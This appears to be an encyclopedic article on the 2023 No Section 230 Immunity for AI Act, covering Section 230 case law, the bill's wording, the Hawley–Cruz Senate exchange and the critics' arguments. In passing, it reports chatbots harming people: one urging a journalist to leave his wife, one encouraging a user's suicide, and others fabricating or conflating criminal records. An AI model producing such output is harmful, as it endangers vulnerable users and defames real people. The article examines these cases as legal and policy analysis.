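# The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 (S. 1993)

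## Section 230 and what the bill would have changed

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) was a United States Senate bill that would have stopped online services from using Section 230, a 1996 liability shield, against claims involving generative AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it on 14 June 2023 with one cosponsor, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. On 13 December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. His fellow Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). The official record on GovInfo (2023) shows the bill going only to the Commerce Committee. It never left the committee and expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025.

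### How Section 230 works

Section 230's immunity began as a reaction to a libel case. Prodigy, an early online service, ran message boards and deleted posts that broke its rules. In 1995 a New York trial court ruled that this made Prodigy a publisher, liable like a newspaper for libels it had failed to delete. Four years earlier, a federal court had treated its rival CompuServe, which did not review posts, more like a newsstand, liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. A company that moderated its boards was therefore legally worse off than one that left them alone. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in the Congressional Research Service overview *Section 230*, describe how Congress set out to reverse the Prodigy ruling and how courts then applied the new law well beyond that purpose.

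Section 230's main provision, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". The statute defines an interactive computer service, roughly, as anything that gives multiple users access to a server, and courts have applied the term to Google, Facebook, Amazon, web hosts, libraries, and employers. It defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information online. A company that is both has no immunity for content it helped to create or develop.

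A court applying (c)(1) therefore works through three questions:

1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker?
3. Did the information come from another information content provider?

The defence fails if the answer to any of these questions is no. Courts have read the second question broadly since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which a federal appeals court held that (c)(1) protected AOL even though the victim of a hoax advertisement had told the company about it. A service can often use the defence to have a case dismissed before trial, which is much of the immunity's value.

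Subsection (c)(2)(A) separately protects a service that, in good faith, removes or restricts material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". Subsection (c)(1) has no good-faith condition. Many courts also apply (c)(1) to removals, so a service sued for deleting a post may have two defences.

Subsection (e) lists the exceptions. Section 230 is no defence to a federal criminal prosecution, and it does not limit intellectual property law, though courts disagree on whether that includes state intellectual property law. States may enforce only laws that are consistent with Section 230. Another exception covers communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims, which S. 1993 later borrowed from.

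### The material contribution test

The word "development" causes most of the difficulty. A website that sorts or formats users' content, or prompts users for it, helps shape nearly everything on its pages. If courts counted all of that as development, almost no website would be immune. The leading interpretation came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in a case about Roommates.com, a website that matched people renting out spare rooms with people looking for one.

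Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for them. To sign up, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, along with their preferences for a roommate on the same points. The site displayed the answers on profile pages and used them to filter searches and email alerts. It also offered a blank box headed "Additional Comments". Two fair housing groups sued, alleging illegal housing discrimination.

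Kozinski (2008), writing for the majority in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, held that the site had no immunity for its questions, for the profiles it built from the compulsory answers, or for the search and email systems that used them. The site kept its immunity for the comments box, even though some subscribers had typed blunt racial preferences into it, because it had not asked for those preferences and published the comments as written. Under what is now called the material contribution test, a website develops unlawful content "if it contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Kozinski gave an example that is useful for chatbots. An editor who fixes the spelling in a user's message stays immune, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork" loses immunity because the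 deletion makes the message libelous.

Three of the eleven judges dissented on the profiles and the search system. They objected that sorting and drop-down menus are ordinary website functions, and that services could no longer tell where immunity ended.

A year later the Tenth Circuit applied the test to Accusearch, whose website sold people's telephone records. Customers placed orders, outside researchers obtained the records, and Accusearch passed them on, although federal law barred phone companies from disclosing them without the phone customer's consent. The company argued that the records already existed and that it had created nothing. Hartz (2009), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, answered that exposing confidential records to public view does "develop" them. But a service must also be "responsible" for the development, and he noted that nobody would ordinarily call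 the builder of a highway responsible for a bank robber's escape along it. A service therefore loses immunity only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". Accusearch did so by soliciting orders and paying for records that it knew its researchers obtained by fraud or other illegality.

Accusearch cited an earlier case that AOL had won. AOL had bought stock quotations from a vendor, and a company sued because some of them were wrong about its shares. But AOL had not asked for the errors, and had emailed the vendor to get them corrected. Immunity therefore depends on the defendant's part in the particular feature that makes the content unlawful, such as the disclosure of the phone records or the falsehood of a libel.

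### The bill, clause by clause

The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) is one section long and would have made two insertions in Section 230. The first is a new exception, (e)(6), which opens with the same words as the 2018 sex-trafficking exception: "Nothing in this section (other than subsection (c)(2)(A))". The 2018 exception is limited to particular trafficking and prostitution offences, whereas the AI exception would have covered any civil claim or criminal charge under federal or state law.

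Some of this was redundant, since federal prosecutions and at least federal intellectual property claims already fall outside Section 230. The exception would have added ordinary civil litigation, such as defamation, negligence and defective product claims, and state criminal law. The same opening words would also have lifted Section 230's bar on inconsistent state laws wherever the exception applied, so a state could have passed its own AI liability statute without Section 230 preempting it.

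The exception applied only to claims against "the provider" of a service. Section 230 also protects users, and courts have applied it to an individual who posted somebody else's article on a message board. Under S. 1993, someone who pasted a chatbot's false answer into a forum could still have tried that defence, but the company behind the chatbot could not have.

Then comes the trigger. Immunity would have gone if the conduct underlying the claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence by the interactive computer service". Provision is the obvious case, a company offering a chatbot or image generator to the public. Use is broader. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) pointed out that the bill would reach any claim involving a provider's own use of the technology, whether or not the provider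 was in the business of selling it. The law firm Proskauer, in *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023), suspected that this went beyond what the drafters intended, because their press release spoke of "AI companies" and the text seemed to take in any service with a generative feature built in. (Opponents later made much of this, with autocomplete and moderation tools as their examples.)

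The last few words of the trigger limit its scope. On a plain reading, a social network would keep its immunity if a user uploaded a fake video made with someone else's software, because the network would have neither used nor provided the AI. It would lose that immunity if the user made the video with the network's own generator.

The bill departs furthest from the case law in its use of the word "involves." Suppose a social network uses a language model to translate posts, and the model accurately translates a user's libel. Under the Roommates.com test, the network probably stays immune, since a faithful translation, like a spelling correction, adds nothing to the falsehood. Under S. 1993, the network would lose immunity because the published translation involves the use of generative AI. The bill does not require the AI to have contributed to the illegality.

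The bill would have left (c)(2)(A) in place, so a service could still defend a good-faith removal even if an AI system had carried it out. The service could not also use (c)(1) as a defence, or (c)(2)(B), which covers those who supply other people with filtering tools.

The second insertion, (f)(5), defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a model that can write new text still counts as generative AI when it only ranks posts or repeats a web page word for word. The bill does not define "novel". Read literally, the "and" in the list might exclude a system that produces only text, though a court would more likely treat the list as a set of examples.

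The bill's largest omission is a cause of action, the legal ground on which a person may sue. Senator Hawley's office announced in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) that the bill would "empower" Americans harmed by generative AI to sue AI companies in federal or state court. It would have done so only by removing a defence. The right to sue would still have had to come from some other law, and the Congressional Research Service listed a new right of action as a separate step that Congress could take.

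The bill also set no duty of care, so it gave courts no standard for how accurate a model should be or how much testing a developer owes the public. It had no size threshold, so it would have treated a hobbyist's chatbot the same as Google's. It also had no effective date, so it would have taken effect when signed, and judges would have had to decide whether it applied to content a model had generated before then.

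### An invented criminal record

A website that loses its Section 230 immunity is not necessarily liable, as the Roommates.com case shows. After the 2008 ruling removed most of the site's immunity, the case went back to the trial court, which found that the site had broken housing law and awarded the fair housing groups $494,714.40 in attorney's fees. The site won on a second appeal after four more years of litigation, when *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC* (Kozinski, 2012) held that the housing statutes do not cover the choice of a roommate.

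Now suppose a user asks a chatbot about Daniel Reyes, an accountant, and it replies that Reyes went to prison for embezzlement. Nobody has ever charged Reyes with anything. He sues the chatbot's operator for defamation, and the operator asks the court to dismiss the case under (c)(1).

Under existing law the first two questions are easy. An online chatbot gives many users access to a server, and a defamation claim over its answer treats the company as publisher or speaker. Everything depends on the third question, and to answer it the court has to find out where the falsehood came from:

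- **The chatbot made it up.** Nothing in the training data or the user's question linked Reyes to a crime. The company's system has then supplied the very thing that makes the sentence a libel, much like the editor who deleted "not", and immunity probably fails. The company could reply, as AOL might have, that it never asked for errors. But AOL's errors came from a vendor, and here it is hard to name anyone else who provided the false statement. (Commentators disagree about whether Section 230 covers AI output at all.)
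- **The chatbot repeated a false web page.** This is closer to *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, in which a Google results page wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held Google immune, because its automated trimming of other people's text had not contributed to the libel.
- **The chatbot merged two people.** A plaintiff made this allegation against Microsoft in 2023, over a Bing summary that mixed facts about him with facts about a man of similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact may have had an outside source, but the combination was new. The Congressional Research Service thought that a court might see newly assembled material of this kind as similar to Accusearch, with the company responsible for developing it.

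Under S. 1993, the court would have skipped this inquiry and asked only whether the company provided an interactive computer service and whether the conduct behind the claim involved generative AI. Both are true in all three versions, so the company would have lost the (c)(1) defence in each. The bill would have mattered most in the second version, the repeated web page, where existing law might well have ended the case, and least in the first, where the company would probably have lost its immunity anyway.

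Either way, Reyes has to prove defamation. He must show that the chatbot's answer was a false statement of fact about him and that it reached someone else. He must also show fault, which for a private person generally means at least negligence, and usually some harm to his reputation. The First Amendment may also protect the company. Fault is hard to prove here because no employee wrote the sentence or read it before the user did. Reyes would need evidence of something like careless design, or a complaint that the company ignored. S. 1993 would not have helped him prove fault, and if he failed to do so, the company would win, but later and at greater expense than if it had kept its immunity.

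## The sponsors' case and Ted Cruz's objection

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They set out much of their case at a hearing on 16 May 2023, four weeks before they introduced the bill. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a critic of current AI systems.

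### The case for lawsuits

The sponsors' main argument was about social media. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should not repeat past mistakes, among which he named Section 230. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, recalled that Congress had given online platforms breathing space when the industry was new. He was unhappy with what followed, including child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales.

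Timing makes this argument much stronger. Companies that have long relied on an immunity will fight to keep it, and by 2023 Congress had cut back Section 230 substantially only once, in the 2018 sex-trafficking law. AI companies had not yet had decades to build their businesses around the immunity, so withholding it now would be easier than taking it away later.

Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, used two comparisons that help explain why the sponsors wanted to treat AI companies like manufacturers. He said Congress had decided that a person slandered on a billboard should not be able to sue the billboard company, but if a ladder doesn't work, "you can sue the people that made the ladder". Marcus similarly distinguished between "reproducing content and generating content". A social network that carries a user's post is like the billboard company, while a company whose chatbot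 writes the answer is closer to the ladder maker.

Durbin reminded Altman that he had agreed with Kara Swisher on her podcast earlier that year that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. Altman replied that he did not yet know the right answer. He said that companies like his bore "a lot of responsibility" for their tools, but so did users and the developers who build on those tools.

Under questioning from Graham, Altman went a little further, saying, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." When asked whether OpenAI was claiming any such protection, he answered, "No, I don't think we're saying anything like that." But when Graham asked whether a person harmed by the tool could sue under existing law, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. He declined to claim the immunity, but he did not concede that the law denied it to OpenAI or promise that the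 company's lawyers would never raise it.

Altman, Marcus and several senators wanted a new federal agency, and Altman wanted it to license powerful AI systems. Hawley disagreed because he expected the industry to end up controlling any such agency. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He suggested that Congress could create a federal right of action for people harmed by generative AI and open it to class actions.

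This idea is attractive because injured people can bring their own claims and evidence without waiting for an official to act, and a company has to weigh the risk of damages before it releases a product. Marcus doubted that lawsuits would be enough. He said that cases can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for instance where someone produces billions of pieces of misinformation and no single piece matters much. Hawley answered that the threat of litigation was itself "a powerful tool".

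Altman, puzzled, asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI. Hawley told him "you're not protected by Section 230", but said he knew of no federal right of action that guaranteed an injured person a day in court. Marcus then said that, as far as he knew, nobody had settled whether Section 230 applied. "Well, we could fix that," Hawley said, adding that it would be easy. S. 1993, which he introduced in June, would have settled that question, but it left out the federal right of action, which was the larger part of his proposal.

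### Deepfakes and the September framework

When the sponsors introduced the bill, Senator Hawley's office used the example of deepfakes, which are lifelike false images of real people. It said these people could now suffer "life-destroying consequences" for things they never said or did, and that "companies complicit in this process" should answer for it in court. The example is a good argument for suing a company whose own software makes the image. But much of the damage comes from other people sharing the image, and the bill did not cover networks that merely hosted it.

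Blumenthal called the bill a "first step", and the rest of the plan followed in a one-page framework published by his office. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) dates the announcement to 8 September and notes that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. The framework would require companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them.

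So the two senators wanted both courts and a regulator, despite what Hawley had said in May. They proposed conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff to guard against capture. People would be able to sue over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms that courts recognise, and Congress would clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. The senators also wanted Congress to prohibit some harms directly, including explicit deepfakes of real people made without their consent.

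S. 1993 would have been more useful as part of that plan than on its own. The licensing rules would have given courts a standard for judging a company's conduct, and the new rights of action would have given victims grounds to sue. But on the Senate floor in December, Hawley asked his colleagues to pass only S. 1993.

### Hawley's request

Hawley made the request on 13 December 2023, during the debate on the annual defence bill, so the exchange appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). He asked the Senate to take S. 1993 away from the Commerce Committee, consider it immediately and treat it as passed. If nobody had objected, the Senate would have sent the bill to the House without a committee report, an amendment or a recorded vote.

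He opened by asking whether the biggest technology companies should be the only ones "absolutely immune for anything and everything they do". The rulings against Roommates.com and Accusearch show that this was an exaggeration. His examples were more concrete, but some help his case more than others.

The first was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told a journalist that he was not in love with his wife and should leave her. The journalist probably had no grounds to sue, with or without S. 1993, because advising someone to divorce does not obviously break any law.

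The second was far more serious. A chatbot had asked a user, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it sooner?", and the user had killed himself. Hawley said that the man "took the advice of this technology". Marcus had told what appears to be the same story more cautiously in May, saying that the model "seems to have played a role" in the decision. He had also described the model as open-source, so the company behind the chatbot may not have been one of the giants Hawley was attacking. A bereaved family could plausibly bring a negligence or wrongful death claim over a conversation like this, and a successful Section 230 defence could end the case before anyone examined how the company had designed or tested the product.

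Hawley then said that 58 percent of "kids" had used generative AI in the past year, almost 30 percent for anxiety or mental health issues, 22 percent to resolve issues with friends and 16 percent to deal with family conflicts. He named no source, but the figures match those in *Off Task* (Laird, Dwyer and Grant-Chapman, 2023), a study of technology in schools for the Center for Democracy and Technology. Its online survey covered a nationally representative sample of 1,029 high school students and ran from June to August 2023.

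Hawley quoted the numbers fairly, although the wording leaves unclear whether the 29 percent behind his "almost 30" is a share of all students or only of those who had used the technology. The survey measured use, not harm. Laird and colleagues warned that one wrong piece of mental health advice "could have devastating impacts", but they recommended clearer guidance from schools. The Center for Democracy and Technology opposed S. 1993 and had signed the coalition letter against it two days before Hawley spoke, as TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* records.

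Hawley's favourite comparison was with baby powder. Parents could sue a drug company that put asbestos in it, he said, and when they sued Johnson & Johnson, the company stopped. (Johnson & Johnson denies that its powder contained asbestos.) He preferred lawsuits to detailed rules because damages can change a company's behaviour without Congress having to specify how to make the product. But the baby powder plaintiffs could use well-established law on defective products, and S. 1993 would have left the courts to decide whether that law covers a chatbot's words.

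### Cruz's objection

Ted Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which Hawley wanted to bypass. He agreed with much of Hawley's argument, saying that large technology companies were harming children and censoring speech and that Section 230 was "too broad". But he objected on both procedural and substantive grounds.

Cruz also objected that the Commerce Committee had not debated the bill, heard testimony on it or held a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He said the committee had reported 22 other bills in that Congress, and he offered to work with Hawley on this one. The Judiciary subcommittee had heard testimony on AI and Section 230, but that was before the bill existed, so no witness had discussed its wording. A markup would have been the obvious place to ask whether "use or provision" should cover a social network that translates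 its users' posts. This was Cruz's best argument, though it supported holding a markup more than rejecting the bill.

Cruz also said that investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, more than twice the total for the rest of the world and more than 14 times the figure for China. He gave no source for the numbers. If they are right, America was well ahead, but the figures don't measure how much of that lead depended on immunity from lawsuits. Investors spent this money in the same year that OpenAI's chief executive told the Senate that the company was not claiming Section 230. However, the figures were for startups, which can less easily afford a long lawsuit than Google can. Hawley's bill covered small companies too, though he spoke throughout about the biggest ones.

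Cruz also warned against senators, many of them Democrats, who wanted the government to regulate AI with "a very heavy hand". His warning was a better argument against the September framework, which included licences and audits, than against S. 1993, which contained no regulation of that kind.

His third argument was that repealing Section 230 would increase censorship. He did not explain how, but the usual reasoning is that a service facing lawsuits over its users' posts will delete anything risky. He had made a similar argument a month earlier, when he told Communications Daily that complete repeal would be "very unlikely to reduce the online censorship from Big Tech" (*Cruz Against Section 230 Repeal; GOP at Odds Over Liability Shield*, 2023).

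S. 1993, however, would have kept Section 230 immunity for most claims over users' posts. Cruz's argument therefore applies only to a peripheral part of the bill, its effect on services that run AI on other people's posts. Chatbot makers might respond to liability similarly, by having their systems refuse more questions, but Cruz did not raise this.

Cruz instead wanted to make the immunity conditional. A company would keep Section 230 protection if it maintained "a free and open marketplace for ideas" and lose it if it censored its users. This condition would not have addressed Hawley's second example, a chatbot that encourages a man to kill himself. The chatbot is not censoring anyone, so its operator would have kept any immunity it had.

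Cruz pointed to the sex-trafficking law, which he had cosponsored, as a model of how to change Section 230. He said it had gained 70 Senate cosponsors and extensive committee debate, and that only two senators had voted against it. He then objected, which ended the request. The Senate took no vote, so the episode does not show how many other senators supported the bill.

### The exchange that followed

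Hawley said he remembered Cruz saying at a recent Judiciary Committee hearing that Congress might do best to let people sue technology companies instead of looking for a thousand ways to regulate them. He asked Cruz why AI should be any different.

Cruz said he was "quite open" to using liability against the industry, but in a "focused" and "targeted" way. He thought AI was too important an area of innovation for "simply unleashing trial lawyers to sue the living daylights out of every technology company". He wanted to attach liability to particular conduct, such as harming children or censoring users, whereas S. 1993 attached it to a technology and would have covered every kind of claim. Cruz did not say which claims a narrower bill should allow.

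In his closing reply, Hawley said he wanted AI companies to be as liable as other companies, not more so. If Cruz wanted targeted reform, he said, they could start "with the target of just treat these companies on an even playing field". He argued that parents might win or lose their cases, but that a courtroom was the only place where an ordinary person could face a giant corporation as an equal, because lobbying money drowned such people out in the Senate.

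Hawley exaggerated when he replied that Congress had never given such an immunity to any drug company or to the developers of any other technology. Congress has shielded vaccine makers from many injury claims since 1986, and gun makers from most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of their products since 2005. Hawley also complained at length that users could not sue social networks for deleting their posts, but S. 1993 would hardly have helped them because it left the defence for good-faith removals in place.

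### If Section 230 did not apply, what would the bill have added?

Hawley told the Senate that a parent whose child had received suicide advice from a chatbot could do nothing in court. He also said that when technology companies came before the Judiciary Committee that year, he had asked every witness whether Section 230 covered their AI, and "they all said no". If the witnesses were right, Section 230 would not have stopped that parent from suing.

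The companies' answers were also less clear than Hawley suggested. Durbin and Graham asked the question at the May hearing. Altman said that OpenAI was not claiming the protection, and Montgomery replied that IBM was "not a platform company". Hawley may also have had other hearings in mind, since Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) announced that executives from Microsoft and Nvidia would testify in September.

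A better version of Hawley's argument is that nobody could be sure whether Section 230 protected AI companies. When the bill came out, Axios' *First look* (2023) described it as an attempt to clarify a point on which legal experts and lawmakers had raised doubts, and Hawley's office also used the word "clarify". A company that says it has no immunity can still claim it when sued, and its competitors may never have said they lack it. Even a weak Section 230 defence takes time and money to defeat, and S. 1993 would have spared the plaintiff that stage of the case.

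A witness in later testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee argued more carefully than Hawley had that Section 230, read literally, already excludes a chatbot's output because that output is not information from "another" provider. The witness added that courts had stretched the law before, in the line of cases that began with *Zeran*, and that Congress should act before they did so again. That is a good reason to pass a clarifying law, but it is a much smaller claim than Hawley's because it treats the bill as protection against future rulings, not as what would first allow parents to sue. The bill would clearly have gone further than clarification only for a chatbot that repeats a false web page.

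Cruz's position had a similar weakness. He called the abuses Hawley described "real" and said he was "deeply, deeply concerned" about what technology companies directed at children. Those were reasons to move quickly, but he proposed no hearing date, amendment or alternative text. He could have offered to support a version limited to claims about harm to minors, which would have met his own demand for something targeted.

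In Cruz's defence, waiting would have done little harm if the courts were already willing to hear these cases, as the companies' testimony implied, though it would have badly harmed any family whose case a judge dismissed in the meantime. Cruz later returned to the subject with the Take It Down Act against non-consensual intimate images, which became law in May 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal*. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reported that he also had a 2026 bill to give parents control over children's use of chatbots. His committee held a hearing on Section 230 in March 2026, more than two years after he had objected that S. 1993 had not had one.

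## The industry and civil-liberties case against the wording

TechFreedom (2023), a libertarian-leaning technology policy group, organised the coalition letter sent to the Senate's party leaders, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell, on 11 December 2023. It recruited signatories that rarely work together. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology campaign for civil liberties, while Americans for Prosperity, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the R Street Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance campaign for free markets and smaller government. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also signed, as did the Copia Institute, the think tank of the news site Techdirt, which repeatedly attacked the bill. Joshua Levine of the American Action Forum signed as an individual.

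The signatories acknowledged that defenders of Section 230 disagreed about whether it covers what a chatbot writes. Jess Miers, a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, thought it did, because courts had already protected search engines that generate snippets and suggestions from other people's text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, thought it did not, because a company whose chatbot creates something new has helped to develop it. The signatories complained that the bill would cut this debate short. That objection is weak, since Congress is entitled to settle an open question. Their criticisms of the drafting are stronger, and even someone who thinks chatbot makers deserve no immunity could accept most of them.

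### Autocomplete and the libellous song

The bill defined generative AI by what a system can do, so the letter's signatories argued that it would cover predictive text, autocorrect and perhaps spellcheckers. NetChoice, an industry association that did not sign the letter, had already complained that the bill endangered autocorrect, content recommendations and search engines.

The bill had no exception for any of these tools, so whether the critics were right depends on how each one works. An old-fashioned spellchecker compares a word with a dictionary and offers the nearest matches, so it produces nothing novel. A phone keyboard that predicts the next few words may use a small language model, which can generate novel sentences. Some grammar tools now rewrite whole paragraphs with the same kind of model that runs a chatbot.

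A company whose tool meets the bill's definition of generative AI would lose nothing until someone sued over something the tool did. People have sued over search suggestions, for example. The Congressional Research Service found two federal trial courts that had held search engines immune when plaintiffs called the suggested search terms defamatory. Those courts reasoned that the suggestions showed only what other websites and users had connected with the plaintiff's name. S. 1993 would have taken away that defence if a search engine produced its suggestions with a generative model.

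The signatories' best example was a musician who writes libelous lyrics and has an online service's AI sing them. The musician supplied every false word, so the service would probably stay immune under the material contribution test. It would not be immune under S. 1993, because the lawsuit would be over producing the song, which involved the AI.

They also said that the service could lose immunity even if its tool had not sung the lyrics, "simply because the tool is capable of doing so". This confuses the bill's definition of generative AI with its condition for removing immunity. A system's capabilities determine whether it counts as generative AI, but not whether it had anything to do with the song. A court might still find that the claim involved generative AI if the tool only adjusted the sound levels, but it should not if the musician never opened the tool.

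### Would the exception have swallowed Section 230?

Techdirt made the broadest claim, arguing that the exception would "basically eat the entire law" because companies were building AI into nearly everything. The signatories similarly warned that a social network could face liability for all its users' posts because it offered predictive text or used AI to recommend and moderate posts.

The bill removes immunity only if the "conduct underlying the claim" involves the AI, so offering a tool is not enough. The Ninth Circuit had already interpreted almost the same words, from the 2018 sex-trafficking exception, in *Does v. Reddit, Inc.* (2022). Victims and parents had sued Reddit because users posted sexual images of children. The exception applied only if "the conduct underlying the claim" broke the criminal trafficking law, and the plaintiffs argued that the users' crimes were enough. The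 court disagreed, holding that the facts underlying a claim are those most important to proving it, which in a case against a website means the website's own conduct.

The court relied on a Supreme Court case about a woman who bought a rail ticket in Massachusetts and had an accident in Austria. Her lawsuit was about the accident, so buying the ticket in Massachusetts did not let her sue the Austrian railway in an American court. If someone writes a libel unaided on a social network that also offers an AI writing tool, the tool has even less to do with the libel than the ticket had to do with the accident.

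A court would probably have read S. 1993 the same way. The new exception would have come directly after the 2018 one, and the judges in the Reddit case assumed that identical phrases in neighbouring provisions mean the same thing. The Ninth Circuit (2026) was still applying its Reddit ruling in August 2026.

That ruling does not fully settle how S. 1993 would apply, because the 2018 exception requires conduct that "constitutes" a crime, while S. 1993 required only conduct that "involves" AI. If the network's recommendation system runs on a language model and the plaintiff complains that the network pushed the libel to thousands of people, the AI is part of the conduct at issue even though it wrote nothing. As more networks use such models to rank and translate posts, S. 1993's exception would cover more of what they do. This is a stronger basis for Techdirt's prediction than the fact that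 a company offers AI somewhere in its product.

Defendants could have noted that the U.S. Supreme Court has read "involves" in another statute to mean "necessarily entail". That statute dealt with the legal elements of past convictions, however, so it is only modest support for a narrow reading here. Plaintiffs could have argued for a wider reading. Goldman observed in *Defendants Get Important FOSTA Win in 9th Circuit* that Section 230 does not protect a website's own wrongful conduct in the first place, so an exception for such conduct is irrelevant. Judges try not to read a law in a way that gives it no effect, so they might have given "involves" a wider meaning.

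Techdirt's example of an unrelated image is harder to defend. In that example, Meta loses its immunity for a libelous Facebook post because the user added an AI-generated picture that has nothing to do with the libel. The exception would not cover a picture made with another company's software, and even if Meta's own generator made it, the lawsuit would be about the libelous text.

The signatories did identify a practical problem, however. Users can save an AI image and upload it later, so a network often cannot tell whether its own tool made the image. This would matter whenever the image itself was libelous.

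### The user who reposts a chatbot's lie

S. 1993 would have left users' immunity intact. The signatories gave the example of a malicious user who manipulates ChatGPT into writing a libel and then reposts it. They said that if Section 230 covers AI output at all, the user would be immune under the bill while OpenAI faced the lawsuit.

The bill's text does treat providers and users differently, but the signatories chose the wrong user to illustrate this. To keep the immunity, the user must show that the false statement came from someone else. A person who deliberately coaxed the lie out of the chatbot would probably fail, because that person helped to develop it, much as Accusearch helped to develop confidential phone records by ordering them. Someone who asked an honest question and pasted the false answer into a forum has a better chance. Protecting that person is less perverse than protecting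 the user in the signatories' example, though the bill still gave no reason for treating providers and users differently.

### AI moderation and state speech laws

The signatories' argument about moderation follows from an ordinary reading of the bill. When a user sues over a deleted post, the deletion is the conduct underlying the claim. If a generative model made the decision, the service has used generative AI and can no longer rely on (c)(1). The signatories said courts dismiss most such cases under that provision. The service could still invoke (c)(2)(A), but it would have to show that it acted voluntarily and in good faith. Good faith is a question of fact, so the case may have to go to discovery, in which each side demands documents and testimony from the other.

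The result is odd. A service whose employee deletes a post has two possible defences, while a service whose AI deletes the same post has one. The bill would therefore have given companies a reason to keep people looking at the worst material online, work that has left some moderators with symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress. (A federal court later considered AI moderation under existing law in *Ryan v. X Corp.*)

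The signatories also asked how anyone could establish the good faith of an AI. A court would more likely examine the people who chose the model and wrote its instructions, though this also takes time and money. The signatories' more doubtful claim was that OpenAI might lose the (c)(1) defence in later moderation cases merely because it had used GPT-4 to refine a content policy. OpenAI had given the model a draft policy and some sample posts, studied how it labelled them and why, and then clarified the policy until the labels were right. But a user whose post disappears is suing over the removal, and the use of AI months earlier to draft the rule is much more remote from that claim.

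The signatories cited a March 2023 Texas House bill as an example of what states might do if Section 230 no longer overrode their laws. The bill would have criminalized providing information on how to obtain abortion-inducing drugs and let people sue online services that gave Texans access to it. The signatories predicted many similar state laws against speech that politicians dislike, from LGBTQ content to hate speech.

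The critics overstated the effect on ordinary websites. They said Texas could have enforced its law over a post by anyone, on any service that offered AI tools, again ignoring the words "conduct underlying the claim". But the danger to chatbots was real. If a Texan asks a chatbot how to get abortion pills, the AI composes the answer, and Section 230 could not have stopped the state from punishing the company. The First Amendment might have, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it might limit liability for AI output generally. But a company facing prosecution may have its chatbot refuse the question rather than spend years testing a constitutional defence.

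### Proving the case, and paying for it

The sponsors had a good reply to many of these examples, that a plaintiff would still have to win the case. In *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, Senator Hawley's office quoted him as saying that parents would go to court on the "same terms as anybody else, and make their case".

This reply works well against R Street, which often treated losing immunity as the same as being liable. R Street's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* includes the example of a person who has Google's Gemini correct the grammar and arithmetic in a fraudulent tax return. It says Google "would be liable for tax fraud", supposedly even if Google did not know the figures were false. But tax fraud requires intent, and Section 230 is no defence to a federal prosecution. The list ends with phone cameras that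 use AI to fill in the images they capture. A camera that does this on the phone itself gives nobody access to a server, so its maker probably has no Section 230 immunity to lose.

In a better example on the list, someone writes that Taylor Swift cheated on Travis Kelce and has Grammarly's AI edit the article. R Street said only that Swift could sue Grammarly, which is right. But as a public figure, she would have to prove that Grammarly knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and she would very likely lose.

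R Street's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* describes asking ChatGPT to assume that the actor Tony Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason. ChatGPT invented a rare allergy and added that the story was fictional. The paper points out that a user could cut the disclaimer and publish the rest as fact, and says that OpenAI would then face liability. But OpenAI would have a strong defence even without Section 230, because the user would have known the story was invented and removed the disclaimer.

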